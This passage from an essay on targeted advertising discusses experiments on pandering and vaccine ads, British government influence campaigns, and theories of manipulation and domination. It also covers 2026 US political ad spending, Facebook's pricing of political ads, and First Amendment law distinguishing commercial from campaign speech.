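Voters do punish some of this when they see it. In *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity*, Hersh and Schaffner (2013) tested how people react to promises meant for somebody else. They showed survey respondents messages from an invented candidate for Congress called Williams (*Barack and Mitt, take note*, Yale Alumni Magazine). They randomly varied which group he appealed to, such as the middle class, religious conservatives or Latinos (*When Pandering is Not Persuasive*, the first version of the paper, Hersh and Schaffner, 2011).

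People rarely preferred an appeal to their own group over a general message. People outside the group rated Williams lower, by enough to cancel whatever he had gained.

The risk of losing other voters should discourage candidates from making narrow promises, but only if those voters see them. Suppose 2,000 of a city's 10,000 voters belong to the group a candidate courts, and her appeal wins over 2 in every 100 of them but puts off 1 in every 100 other voters who see it. If everyone sees it on television, she gains 40 votes and loses 80. If she targets the ad so that only a tenth of the other voters see it, she still gains 40 but loses only 8. Hersh and Schaffner similarly write that targeting may let candidates quietly promise benefits to narrow audiences.

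They found that the intended audience doesn't much prefer pandering, so a candidate gains little from it, and that limits the danger. But people in the survey were judging a fictional politician, Williams, and a promise of real money might have tempted them more than Williams's message did.

Candidates can also avoid the penalty by promising nobody anything definite. Tomz and Van Houweling (2009) found in experiments that vague positions could win votes, especially when voters knew the candidates' parties. They trace the habit back to Andrew Jackson, who won the presidency in 1828 with a coalition of people who disagreed with one another. A vague message can go to everyone at once and needs no data. Parties therefore had an incentive to be vague long before targeted advertising, and banning targeted ads would not remove it.

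### Vaccine ads and their price

Public advertisers such as health departments are the best test of whether a good motive makes targeted advertising safe, because they earn nothing from a vaccination and usually aren't asking for a vote. They also have better evidence than most companies publish.

*Digital public health interventions at scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2023) pooled 819 randomised experiments run by 174 public health organisations on Facebook and Instagram in the first year of Covid vaccination. The ads cost $39.4 million and reached 2.1 billion people. In each experiment, the platform withheld the ads from a random group and later asked some people in both groups a question, such as whether vaccines were safe or whether they knew how to get one. The ads raised the share of favourable answers by 0.55 percentage points, from a baseline of 55.7%. Across 2.1 billion people,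 that comes to about 11.6 million changed answers, at $3.41 each.

To estimate how many vaccinations resulted from changed answers, Athey and colleagues compared American counties and found that those with more favourable answers also had more vaccinated people. This suggested about six vaccinations for every ten changed answers, or a cost of $5.68 per vaccination. They acknowledge that the estimate would be wrong if the effect of the ads wore off quickly, or if people who had changed their minds still had trouble getting an appointment. The ads had no clear average effect on people's stated willingness to be vaccinated. Their largest effect was on knowledge of how to get the vaccine, which rose by 1.23 points.

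In *The impact of large-scale social media advertising campaigns on COVID-19 vaccination*, Ho, Breza and colleagues tested whether short Facebook videos by doctors and nurses increased actual vaccinations, and found no effect. They showed the videos in randomly chosen parts of the United States and France in the winter of 2021 to 2022. The videos reached more than 29 million people, and a larger share than usual watched for at least a few seconds. For the American videos that answered common questions, the data rule out an increase of more than about 0.13 percentage points in the share of a county's population getting a first dose. Other versions asked viewers to spread the word, and five people in the United States signed up to do so. Ho and colleagues suggest that by then nearly everyone who could be persuaded had already had the vaccine. Similar videos a year earlier, asking people not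 to travel for Thanksgiving and Christmas, had reduced travel and infections.

An ad with a more surprising messenger may have done better. Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, spent just under $100,000 showing YouTube viewers clips of Donald Trump recommending the vaccine on Fox News. They compared 1,014 counties that received the ads with others that did not, and estimated 103 extra vaccinations per county, or about one for every dollar. The estimate is very uncertain. Even by a fairly lenient standard of evidence, the cost could have been $59 per vaccination, and by the usual standard the ads may have had no effect.

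Good intentions don't make an ad effective. Athey and colleagues note that earlier studies of commercial ads found effects on people's intention to buy of around 10% of the starting level, while the vaccine ads had effects of about 1%. The health bodies were trying to change beliefs that many people held firmly, which most companies don't have to do.

### Candles, dating apps and the Home Office

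Vaccination is an easy case for public advertising, because most people supported the aim and the advertiser usually gave its name. For *Influence government*, Collier, Flynn and colleagues (2022) reviewed 154 public documents to see how British public bodies use the same tools, and found stranger examples. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing and security, used shopping data to find people who had recently bought candles, then played them fire safety ads through their smart speakers. In 2015 a campaign set up fake celebrity profiles on the dating app Tinder and invited young people who matched with them to become organ donors.

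Britain's National Crime Agency aimed ads at people aged 14 to 20 who were interested in gaming. If they searched Google for services that knock websites offline, an ad warned them that buying such an attack was illegal. British purchases of these attacks stopped growing during the six-month campaign, while they rose sharply in comparable countries. This is one of the few cases where the researchers found good evidence that an ad had worked, because officials usually have nothing like sales to count.

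British public bodies also have their own incentives. Collier and colleagues describe officials under pressure to look innovative and save money, and marketing agencies with a reason to exaggerate their results. An official can get credit for a clever campaign whether or not it helps anyone, whereas a shop owner finds out when a bad ad has wasted money.

Some campaigns had aims that their audience might have rejected. The Home Office secretly funded SuperSisters, a lifestyle website for Muslim teenagers. Another campaign put messages for young Black Londoners in chicken restaurants. Collier and colleagues point out that people were furious about the restaurant messages, which everyone could see, while the same campaign's online ads attracted little attention. Dark ads escape criticism in the same way whether a party or a ministry pays for them.

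To prevent discrimination, Meta has removed many of the categories that let advertisers pick people directly by religion or race, but this doesn't necessarily stop such targeting. *Influence government, platform power and the patchwork profile* (Collier, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) examines how public bodies still reached Muslim communities by combining places, interests and habits into a "patchwork profile". The platform may then show the ad to people well outside the intended group because they seem likely to respond. This matters less to a shop, which can sell to anyone, than to a government, which wastes money and may offend people when it sends warnings about extremism to those who have nothing to do with it.

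### Why good aims may not be enough

Noggle (2021) writes in *Manipulation in Politics* that attempts to steer people towards better choices may be undesirable on balance if they undermine autonomy, even when they leave people better off. The argument that it is wrong to use people as mere means, without caring whether they agree, applies to a government ministry as much as to a political party.

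This objection doesn't cover every public ad. Someone who has just bought candles and hears that candles cause fires has been given a relevant reason to be careful at a useful moment. She might still dislike the Home Office knowing about her shopping, but that is a complaint about privacy. The objection applies more clearly to the Tinder profiles, which got young people's attention by pretending to be somebody who wanted to meet them.

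A second worry is that a public body's aims depend on who runs it. A health department might build a list of parents who are nervous about vaccines, to reassure them. If an election then brings in a health minister who thinks vaccines are dangerous, that minister inherits the list, the contracts and the staff who know how to use them. A company's aims are more predictable, if less admirable, since a new chief executive will almost certainly also want a profit.

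Marianna Capasso gives a more general version of this worry in the book on online manipulation edited by Jongepier and Klenk. She starts from the republican tradition in political philosophy (unrelated to the American party), particularly the work of Philip Pettit. Pettit thinks a person can be unfree even when nobody interferes with her choices, whereas liberals usually say that she is free. A slave with a kind master may spend his whole life doing as he likes, but he isn't free, because the master could interfere at any moment and the slave has no say in it. Pettit calls it domination when someone has a power to interfere in your choices that you don't control.

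Interference without domination is also possible. A tax interferes with the people who pay it, but they share control over it if they can vote against it, challenge it in court and campaign to repeal it. Capasso therefore asks both whether online influence manipulates people and whether they have any control over it. She defines manipulation as presenting someone's options in a distorted way that leaves them unsure how and why it was done. She calls it an invasion when the person can't check it or fight back.

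For Capasso, good intentions make no difference, because "a benevolent manipulator remains someone who has the power to manipulate." Telling people they are being manipulated isn't enough either, because a person who knows that somebody is steering her but can do nothing about it is still under that person's control. Capasso wants regulators, courts, ombudsmen and a critical press to give people ways to contest the practice, but she leaves the question of how much control would be enough for later work.

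On this view, SuperSisters was wrong even if every article was sensible and every reader enjoyed it. The teenagers didn't know about the Home Office's influence, so they couldn't object to it, and they had no say in what SuperSisters published next.

But the master in Pettit's example could do whatever he liked to the slave, while the vaccine ads changed about one answer in 180. It seems odd to call a power domination when it hardly ever affects people. Capasso can reply that the same state also runs the police and the schools, and that a National Crime Agency ad draws on data from its officers' visits to teenagers' homes. The argument is therefore strongest for policing and weakest for a leaflet-style ad about flu jabs. It also applies to companies, and Capasso's main worry is the large technology firms. They answer to customers and shareholders, but most of the people they influence have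 no vote in how they do it.

### The reply from outcomes

A welfarist judges what people do by how well others' lives go as a result, and so has an obvious reason to favour the vaccination ads. Larsen and colleagues cite an estimate that in late 2021 every 124 completed courses of vaccination prevented one death. If each extra first dose from their Trump ads led to a completed course, the ads saved 839 lives at $115 each. At the higher cost that Athey and colleagues calculated, each life would still have cost only about $700. An objection to a health department buying YouTube ads would have to be very strong to outweigh those lives.

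Staying silent also has drawbacks for the state. Collier and colleagues, who are mostly critical of the British campaigns, accept that fraudsters, sellers of criminal services and extremist groups already use targeted messages, and that the state may have a duty to answer them where their audience is.

The welfarist's case depends on the figures. If the truth is closer to what Ho and colleagues found, a campaign may intrude on millions of people and save nobody. Welfarists also have to count the harm done when a secret campaign is exposed. People who learn that a government paid for their favourite website may also stop believing the government's health advice, and they may be the ones who most need it.

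Welfarists and republicans disagree least about openness. A welfarist should want campaigns published and open to challenge, because outsiders catch mistakes that officials have a reason to overlook. A republican can accept the vaccine ads as long as people can find out about them and contest them. The two would conflict only if a campaign had to be secret to save lives. The experiments with warnings and labels suggest that this is rare, because telling people about an attempt to persuade them reduced its effect only slightly.

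### Motive or fit

An advertiser's motive explains little about how dangerous its targeted advertising is. Two companies that both want a profit treat their customers very differently if one depends on satisfied cyclists and the other on people who can't stop betting. A state government is meant to serve the public, but it has a reason to welcome heavy gambling losses if it taxes them. In these examples, the danger to the person who sees the ad depends mainly on how closely the advertiser's gain matches what is good for that person.

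Motive matters more when the incentives are weak. A mayor in her last term can lie without having to face voters again, and an official whose campaign nobody evaluates can waste money or frighten people without consequences. Much then depends on whether the person in charge is decent. But decency is a poor safeguard, because outsiders can't observe it and the next person in the job may lack it.

A fit between the advertiser's interests and the recipient's is also less reassuring in politics. When the bicycle shop and its customer both gain, usually nobody else loses much. But a candidate can serve the recipients of her ad by promising them something at everyone else's expense, such as a tax break for one group of homeowners that every other household pays for. If she wins and keeps the promise, she has been honest with the homeowners and they have got what they wanted, but the voters who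 never saw the ad are worse off.

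## Money, data and reach

A dishonest advertiser can do only as much harm as its money and data allow, and companies have far more money than campaigns. *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026), from WPP Media, which buys ads for large companies, puts the world's advertising revenue at $1.3 trillion this year, excluding American political ads. *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $12.06 Billion* (2026), from Political Wire, puts spending on those ads at $12.06 billion over the two years up to the November 2026 midterm elections.

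The political figure comes from AdImpact, a firm that tracks ads. According to Axios' *2026 midterm elections projected to set new advertising record* (2025), the figure covers broadcast and satellite television, local cable, streaming, radio and the main digital platforms, which carry most political ads but not all. Five days before the election, Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put the total at just over $7 billion, when AdImpact's already exceeded $11 billion.

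The fairest comparison is between political and other advertising in the United States in the same year. About $1.9 billion of the political money was spent in 2025, leaving roughly $10.2 billion for 2026. WPP Media expects American advertising to grow by 11.9% in 2026 without political ads and by 13.9% with them, according to MediaNews4U (2026). If WPP Media counts political ads much as AdImpact does, those rates imply about $450 billion of other American advertising, or 44 times the political sum.

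The gap is probably wider online. *Political ad spending reaches $6.1 billion as 2026 midterm cycle accelerates* (2026) reports a projection that broadcast television would take 48% of the political money, streaming 23% and digital platforms 14%, or about $1.6 billion. Meta's Advantage+ campaigns bring in more than $75 billion a year, or about $1.6 billion every eight days.

### A few contests in a few weeks

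The $450 billion spent on advertising comes to about $1,700 per American adult, but it covers everything a person might buy in a year. Political money goes to far fewer choices. The Texas Senate race between James Talarico and Ken Paxton drew $600 million of advertising, according to *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (Greenwood, 2026). Texas has about 18 million registered voters, so roughly $33 was spent per voter on a single decision. Seven states accounted for nearly half of the national political total.

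Most of the money also arrives late. The table uses AdImpact's running totals, including those published a week before the election in *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $11.21 Billion* (Katz, 2026) and on election day in *Election Day Insights Center* (AdImpact, 2026).

| Period | Total by the end of it | Average spending per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1.86 billion | $5 million |
| 1 January to 26 August 2026 | $6.1 billion | $18 million |
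| 27 August to 27 October | $11.21 billion | $82 million |
| 28 October to 3 November | $11.87 billion | $94 million |

Almost half of the money was spent in the last ten weeks. A false claim in a close Senate race can therefore have a lot of money behind it when rivals have the least time to answer. Most commercial claims have much less money behind them, and people have longer to complain about them.

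This comparison works less well for products that whole industries promote. If ten bookmakers each spend a modest amount, a gambler who sees all their ads has in effect seen one large campaign for gambling. The averages also understate how many ads some people see, because the delivery algorithm shows more to people who are likely to respond. Advertisers may spend hundreds of dollars a year targeting a heavy gambler's habit, and unlike election advertising, gambling advertising has no fixed end date.

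### Do rival campaigns cancel out?

Political ad spending might be less dangerous than its size suggests, because opposing ads can cancel each other out. Greenwood reports that Republicans and their allies spent $5.51 billion on ads in the 2026 cycle, while Democrats and their allies spent $5.11 billion. If a dollar had the same effect on either side, all but $400 million would cancel out. Commercial ads also cancel out when rivals compete for the same customers, as two phone makers do, but bookmakers' ads don't because they all encourage betting.

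National totals can hide very unequal contests, though. If two parties each spend $50 million across the same two states, but one puts $40 million into the first and the other puts $40 million into the second, each outspends the other four to one in one state.

Opposing ads must also reach the same people to cancel out each other's effect on opinions, but Allcott and colleagues found that partisans mostly saw their own party's ads. The effects on the election result may still balance if each party brings out its own supporters in equal numbers, but most partisans won't see the other side's answer to a false claim.

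One party may also gain an advantage by adopting targeted advertising before its rivals. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues describe how Britain's Conservatives aimed personalised messages at supporters in swing constituencies in 2015. They argue that such an advantage lasts only until competitors copy the method, but an election can easily take place before then.

*Targeted Advertising in Elections* (2025) uses a mathematical model in which a challenger may leave things out but cannot lie. Suppose some voters want lower bus fares and others want higher fares and better buses. If everyone knew the challenger's plan, the two groups could not both prefer it to the present fare. But if the challenger tells each group a different part of the plan, both may expect a change they would like, and the challenger can win an election it could not win with public messages alone. When both candidates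 target voters and can advertise each other's policies as well as their own, the model predicts that voters learn everything. That is the best theoretical argument that the two sides' targeting cancels out, but it depends on each candidate being able to reach the people the other has misled. Real campaigns often can't see whom a rival's dark ads have reached, and Facebook may charge them extra to reach those people.

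### What shops and campaigns know

A shop's records describe the behaviour it wants to influence. The bicycle shop knows what each customer bought, what they paid and which pages they looked at first. Sky Betting's records were much more detailed, with about 500 facts on each customer.

Campaigns have no record of how each person voted, which is what they care about most, and even the record of who turned out is updated only after an election. The consumer data they buy from brokers do little to fill the gap, since Hersh found that a few public facts predicted votes far better. A shop can see a change in its customers' tastes in this week's sales, while a campaign may not learn that its model was wrong until polling day.

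Voter files cover more people than shops' records do. The database that Trump's team used in 2016 had records on almost 200 million Americans, while a bicycle shop knows only about people who have dealt with it or whose data it has bought. A customer who dislikes this can shop elsewhere, but in almost every American state, a person who wants to vote has to be on the register.

The two kinds of data therefore suit different abuses. An advertiser can use purchase and browsing records to find a weakness, such as betting every night, and to see within days whether an offer exploited it. A voter file identifies a rival's likely supporters across a whole state, so it is better suited to deciding whom to ignore or discourage, as with the "Deterrence" group.

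### The price of reaching the other side

Facebook's auction favours ads that the platform expects people to respond to, so an ad it expects them to ignore needs a higher bid. For *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, researchers registered as political advertisers and spent more than $13,000 on Facebook to measure what this costs a campaign. They mostly ran copies of real ads for Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump from the same account, at the same time and with the same budgets.

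On the first day of one test, the Sanders ad cost $15.39 per 1,000 showings to users whom Facebook classed as conservative, while the Trump ad cost $10.98. At those prices, $10,000 would buy about 911,000 showings of the Trump ad to conservatives, or about 650,000 of the Sanders ad. Among users classed as liberal, the Trump ad cost more. A neutral ad that encouraged people to vote cost about the same for both groups.

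The cost gap grew as the ads ran. The researchers limited each ad to one showing per person per week, so Facebook had to look beyond the people who were easiest to reach. Reaching the first 1,000 liberals with the Sanders ad cost about $5, and the first 1,000 conservatives about $10. Once the ad had reached 10,000 people in each group, another 1,000 cost about $15 among liberals and $37 among conservatives. Over the week, a campaign paid two to four times as much as its competitor to reach the competitor's natural audience.

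To test whether the price difference came only from conservatives reacting badly to Sanders, the researchers made ads that looked identical to users and sent anyone who clicked to a government page about registering to vote. They gave Facebook's software a different page for each ad, taken from one of the candidates' websites. The ad that appeared to Facebook to lead to Sanders's site still cost 1.5 times as much to show to conservatives as the one that appeared to lead to Trump's. Because users saw identical ads, their reactions could not explain the difference, so Facebook was setting prices at least partly from its own prediction of how they would react.

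These were the researchers' own ads. Delivery didn't differ by party when the audience was campaign donors, and it was less skewed in larger audiences.

Later tests with real parties found smaller differences. *The Cost of Reach* describes a test of 135 identical ads placed through the accounts of three Dutch parties during the 2022 municipal elections. One party paid 9% to 11% less per 1,000 users, but parties did not always pay less to reach the audiences for whom the researchers expected their ads to be most relevant. Women, young people and people with less education cost more to reach. Votta, Kruschinski and colleagues, in *United in Diversity, Divided by Algorithms*, ran 630 identical ads for 30 parties in eight countries during the 2024 European election. Within a country, one party could pay up to 27% more or less than others, but the average difference was 4%. Parties paid only slightly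 less when an audience's age and gender matched those of their voters.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones. The later ads carried the same text for every party, and the European test didn't choose audiences by their politics, so the results mainly show how much a party's name affects the price. The 2019 experiment aimed a partisan message at an audience from the other side, as a campaign does when it tries to win over opponents.

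In real campaigns the differences are much larger, though harder to interpret. Bär, Pierri and colleagues (2023) examined 81,549 ads from Germany's 2021 election in *Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram*. The Greens averaged 36 showings per euro, and the far-right AfD averaged 203. The parties chose different audiences and wrote different ads, so the algorithm may explain only part of the gap. Populists don't always pay less. In Australia's 2022 election, the populist United Australia Party paid A$42.20 per 1,000 showings, more than any other major party and well over twice Labor's price, according to *Political Advertising on Facebook During the 2022 Australian Federal Election* (2025).

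The same pricing does little harm in commerce. Votta and colleagues point out that a company selling cat toys doesn't compete directly with one selling dog toys, whereas parties compete for the same voters. A bicycle shop saves money if the system steers its ad away from people who hate cycling, but a candidate who wants to correct a lie has to reach the people who believed it, and they are often the most expensive for her to reach. Bär and colleagues mention separate auctions for political and commercial ads as a possible remedy. That would stop campaigns bidding against shops, but one candidate could still pay more than another unless the auction also stopped using the platform's predictions.

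### Challengers, incumbents and small firms

Facebook ads are cheap enough for candidates who could not afford television. *Political Advertising Online and Offline* (Fowler, Franz and colleagues, 2020) found that many more candidates advertised on Facebook than on television in the 2018 American elections, especially in minor races. Of nearly 7,300 candidates, about 6,000 advertised only on Facebook and 242 only on television, according to Washington State University's *Facebook political ads more partisan, less negative than TV*. Travis Ridout, one of the researchers, said this could help challengers and little-known candidates.

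The best-known example is Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who beat the long-serving congressman Joe Crowley in a 2018 Democratic primary. The Intercept (2019) reports that she spent about half of her $164,000 on Facebook ads, while Crowley spent more than $3 million, including $82,500 on polls that showed him well ahead. But she also had volunteers knocking on doors, and her win is weak evidence that the ads work for challengers, since many others bought similar ads and lost. Counts of which candidates advertise also don't show which ones gain votes from it.

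*Competition, Politics, & Social Media* (2020) models a race in which the incumbent can reach the whole electorate more easily than a challenger can. In this model, restricting targeted ads hurts the challenger more. Duke Science & Society similarly judged in a brief that the platforms' bans on political ads around the 2020 election probably hurt poorer campaigns most, because richer ones had the staff and contacts to find ways around them.

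Cheap ads can also help incumbents. In Mexico, non-partisan groups used Facebook ads to tell voters about irregularities in their local government's spending. EGAP's *How non-partisan social media ad campaigns can improve electoral accountability* reports that the governing party's vote share rose by 6.1 percentage points where the ads showed few or no irregularities, and fell by 2.4 points where they showed more, though that drop could be due to chance. The gain was larger where the ads reached more voters.

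Ad prices don't consistently favour incumbents or challengers. Jensen (2026) reports in *Who decides which political ads you see online?* that Facebook charged India's governing party, the BJP, less than its rivals in nine of ten elections. But Votta and colleagues found that accounts with a history of heavy spending tended to pay more, which should help newcomers slightly. Cheap targeting clearly lets more outsiders compete, but there is little evidence that it helps them win.

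There is even less evidence on small firms. State of the Screens' *In Defense of Targeting* summarises an argument by the media critic Jeff Jarvis that targeting helps new businesses as well as new candidates, because it reaches relevant people at lower cost. A simple calculation supports this argument. Suppose 2,000 of the 400,000 people who watch a local television channel might buy a bicycle. At $10 per 1,000 viewers, an ad costs $4,000, or $2 per possible buyer. A Facebook ad at $25 per 1,000 that reaches those 2,000 people and 2,000 others costs $100, or 5 cents per possible buyer.

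But a small shop gets less from the delivery algorithm than a chain does. A chain that sells hundreds of bicycles a week through its ads may finish Meta's learning phase in a day, while a shop that sells four may never finish it. The shop can choose an easier goal, such as clicks, but then, like the candidate, it pays for something other than what it wants.

### The company that sells to both

Meta can match the bicycle shop's customer list and the candidate's voter file to the same person's account. Facebook accepts up to 15 kinds of identifying detail for this matching. *Ad Delivery Algorithms* describes how Facebook can also work out people's politics from their profiles, the pages they like, their friends and probably what they do on other websites. The shop and the candidate each see only the results of their own ads, while Meta sees how the same person responds to both, and to the ads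 of the candidate's rival.

Political advertisers have little influence over the platforms because they bring in so little of the revenue. The Brennan Center's *Online Ad Spending in 2024 Election Totaled at Least $1.9 Billion* (2025) adds up spending on Meta, Google, Snap and X. When the European Union required more disclosure about political ads, Meta and Google stopped accepting them there. Jensen thinks such withdrawals may hurt small parties most, since they have few other cheap ways to reach voters.

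Campaigns are also leaving more of the choice of audience to the platform. In Germany, parties mostly excluded certain people and let Meta choose among everyone else. Jensen discusses New Zealand's National Party, which ran more than 500 ads on Facebook and Instagram this year, 92 of which only men saw. She warns that the delivery algorithm may have produced such audiences. An audience with no women at all more likely reflects a deliberate setting, though, because the skew that Bär and colleagues found in Europe was far smaller. If an ad's audience was 60% male, a voter couldn't tell from the totals whether the party or Meta was responsible. *Ad Delivery Algorithms* warned in 2019 that broader targeting could give the platform even more influence over who sees an ad. A rule that stopped parties choosing their audiences would therefore leave more of that choice to Meta.

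## How American law separates commercial from political advertising

An American legislature would struggle to pass a law that stopped political parties from choosing who sees their ads. The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and judges protect campaign speech more strongly than almost any other kind. They protect product advertising less, so governments can act against a misleading yogurt ad far more easily than a misleading ad for a candidate.

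### From a submarine to an electricity company

In *Valentine v. Chrestensen* (1942), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution did not protect product advertising, a rule that lasted more than thirty years. Chrestensen owned an old navy submarine and charged people to tour it. New York's police told him that he could not hand out advertising leaflets in the street but could hand out a protest, so he printed a protest against the city's dock department on the back of his ad. The police stopped him anyway. The Supreme Court sided with the police, reasoning that otherwise any merchant could escape the ban by adding "a civic appeal, or a moral platitude" to an ad. According to the university-based Free Speech Center's article on the case, the justices cited neither a reason nor a precedent for leaving advertising unprotected.

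The Court changed course in 1976, when it struck down Virginia's ban on advertising prescription drug prices. Oxford University Press's edited version of the opinion for students mentions prices ranging from $1.20 to $9.00. Patients who never see prices can't tell which pharmacy charges less.

Four years later came the U.S. Supreme Court's *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980). New York had banned electricity companies from promoting electricity during the fuel shortage of 1973, and kept the ban after the shortage eased. The justices set out four steps for judging such a rule:

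1. The ad must concern a lawful activity and must not be misleading. If it fails here, the government may ban it.
2. The government must have a substantial interest in restricting the ad.
3. The restriction must directly advance that interest.
4. The restriction must not go further than necessary.

Saving energy was a substantial interest, and less advertising would mean less demand. But the ban failed the fourth step because it also covered ads for equipment that would save energy.

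On the same day, the justices ruled that electricity companies have full protection when they comment on public issues. An oil company therefore has less protection when it advertises petrol than when it campaigns against a fuel tax. A petrol ad that mentions the environment gets no extra protection, because almost any product can be linked to some public debate.

Limits on what campaigns say, or on what they spend to say it, face a much harder test called strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government must have a compelling interest, not just a substantial one, and must serve it in the way that restricts speech least.

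The test for commercial ads makes it easier to ban false ads than exploitative ones. A bookmaker that offers a free bet to someone who gambles every night may be telling the truth about a lawful product, so a ban on the offer would have to pass the other three steps. In 1999 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on broadcasting casino ads in states where casinos were legal, partly because Congress had exempted casinos run by Native American tribes.

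### One false claim in two ads

Suppose a yogurt company shows parents who have just bought cough medicine an ad that falsely claims "One pot a day halves your child's risk of catching a cold". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act without showing that the company meant to deceive anyone. Making a health claim without already having good evidence for it is itself illegal. State governments and rival yogurt makers can also sue. The First Amendment is no defence, because the ad is misleading and so fails the first step of the test.

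In 2010 Dannon agreed to stop claiming that its DanActive drink helped people avoid colds and flu, and to pay 39 states $21 million over that and other health claims.

Suppose a candidate for mayor shows the same parents an ad that reads "One pot of yogurt a day halves your child's risk of catching a cold, and my opponent voted to take it out of school lunches." The opponent did vote that way, but the health claim is as false as before. The FTC has no power over the ad, because the candidate isn't selling yogurt. The opponent could hardly sue for defamation over a false statement about yogurt. If the ad had lied about her instead, she would have to prove that the candidate knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. A television station could refuse the company's ad as misleading, but once it sells airtime to the candidate, federal law forbids it to censor the ad.

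Some states tried to punish campaign lies directly. Ohio made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly publish a false statement about a candidate to influence an election. A first offence carried up to six months in prison or a $5,000 fine. In 2010 Congressman Steven Driehaus complained to the state's elections commission about Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group. The group had accused him in a press release of voting for "taxpayer-funded abortion" by supporting Barack Obama's health reform. A panel of the commission found probable cause that the group had broken the law. Driehaus then lost the election and dropped his complaint, but the group continued its own lawsuit against the state.

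In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2016), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down Ohio's law against campaign lies. The judges accepted that the state had a compelling interest in fair elections but found the law a poor way to serve it. The law covered lies that didn't matter, such as one about a candidate's shoe size, and could punish a billboard company for putting up somebody else's message. A ruling might also come only after the vote, too late to help the candidate who had been lied about. Other courts have struck down similar laws in Minnesota, Massachusetts and Washington.

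Even if Ohio's law had survived, it wouldn't have covered the candidate's yogurt claim, because the false part was not about a candidate.

### Data, phone calls and email

The First Amendment also limits how governments can regulate the data behind an ad. *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned the salespeople drug companies send to doctors' offices. These visits work better if the salesperson knows what each doctor prescribes. Pharmacies sell prescription records to data firms, which lease reports on individual doctors to the drug companies, so the visits are a form of list targeting done in person.

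Vermont barred pharmacies from selling or sharing these records for marketing, and drug companies from using them for marketing, unless the doctor consented. Others could still use the records for purposes such as health research. The Court struck the law down 6–3, with Justice Anthony Kennedy writing that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech" (Free Speech Center, *Sorrell v. IMS Health*). *Supreme Court Invalidates Vermont Law Limiting Data Mining for Pharmaceutical "Detailing"* (Corn-Revere, 2011) interprets the ruling to mean that governments cannot restrict commercial speech on the theory that it is too persuasive.

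This is a problem for anyone who wants to protect gamblers from targeting, because a law that stopped only bookmakers from using betting records to choose their audience would look much like Vermont's. Kennedy left more room for a privacy law that restricts nearly everyone, with only a few narrow exceptions. Exempting campaigns may therefore weaken a privacy law in court, because each exemption makes it look less like a protection for privacy and more like a rule against marketing.

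Most American rules on contacting people exempt campaigns, usually because legislators wrote them to cover selling. The table compares a large chain of bicycle shops with a candidate for mayor.

| What the advertiser does | Bicycle chain | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Has a person call a number on the national Do Not Call Registry | Generally illegal unless the person is a recent customer or has agreed to it | Legal |
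| Makes a recorded call to a mobile phone | Needs consent | Needs consent |
| Sends a mass email | Must give a postal address and a working way to unsubscribe | No such duty under the federal law on commercial email |
| Shares Californians' data to target ads | Must stop if the person objects | Outside the state's main privacy law |

California's law covers only for-profit businesses, so it does not apply to political campaigns. It also exempts many small businesses. A bicycle shop, for example, is exempt unless it has annual revenue above about $26 million or trades data on at least 100,000 people or households. The law also excludes information that the government lawfully makes public, including much of a voter file. Because data brokers are businesses, Californians can tell them to delete their personal information, which indirectly limits what campaigns can buy. A few states, including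 Colorado, extend their privacy laws to non-profit organisations.

Telemarketers complained in 2003 that the Do Not Call Registry was unfair because it restricted them and spared charities. A federal judge agreed, but an appeals court reversed him the next year, reasoning that the government could start with the sales calls that caused most of the trouble. Political consultants brought the opposite complaint to the Supreme Court in 2020. They wanted to make automated calls to mobile phones, which Congress had allowed for collecting debts owed to the government. The justices agreed that this exception was unconstitutional, but they removed only the exception, so the consultants still couldn't make their calls.

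The second case shows that a rule can apply to campaigns if it applies to everyone, so the Constitution doesn't explain all the exemptions. The legislators who wrote them also need to phone and email voters.

The exemptions are hardest to defend for fundraising, where a campaign's interests are most like a casino's. A person who has given $20 to a candidate can receive several emails a day asking for more, without the unsubscribe link that commercial emails must include. Consumer law does cover some fundraising practices. In 2023 an appeals court allowed Minnesota's attorney general to investigate WinRed, a company that processes donations to Republicans, over pre-checked boxes that made one-time donations recurring.

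### Why judges protect campaigns more

Judges give three main reasons for the distinction, and targeted advertising puts a strain on at least two of them.

American law protects political advertising more than commercial advertising partly because it values political debate. Voters can't govern themselves unless people may criticise those in power, even unfairly, and American judges would rather see a lie answered than punished. Answering a lie works for a television ad, but badly for dark ads, which rivals rarely see.

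Another reason is that sellers can check their claims, since, as the justices noted in *Central Hudson*, companies know their products well and can judge whether their ads are accurate. The justices also called commercial speech "a hardy breed of expression", meaning that a company with something to sell will keep advertising under strict rules that might make a private citizen give up. A yogurt maker can run a trial before it promises fewer colds, but a candidate can rarely test a policy first. But some political claims are easy to check, such as how an opponent voted, and Ohio's law specifically covered claims about voting records. Even under that law, the dispute between Driehaus and Susan B. Anthony List was partly about what counts as paying for abortion, which no test could settle.

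The third reason is that incumbents would be policing their rivals. Anyone in Ohio could file a complaint, including the state's top elections official, and the main beneficiaries were candidates who could gain from a public finding against an opponent. Suppose an incumbent files a weak complaint three weeks before the vote. A panel finds probable cause within days, newspapers report that her critic has probably lied, and the critic spends the rest of the campaign preparing for a hearing. The final ruling comes after polling day, so the complaint has helped her campaign even if she loses the case. Ohio's own attorney general told the Supreme Court that people used the process this way. In the Driehaus case, the billboard company refused to put up the group's message after Driehaus's lawyers threatened the company.

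An official who regulates campaign ads may have a stake in the election, whereas one who regulates yogurt ads seldom has a comparable interest. This is a strong argument against any rule that requires officials to decide which campaign claims are true. It is a much weaker argument against requiring every political ad to appear in a public archive, since no one has to judge the ad's contents. It gives almost no support to the exemption of political calls from the Do Not Call rules. A voter who asks not to be phoned has made that decision herself, and no incumbent can use it to silence a challenger without also silencing her own campaign.

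### Critics who want sellers freer, and critics who want campaigns tied

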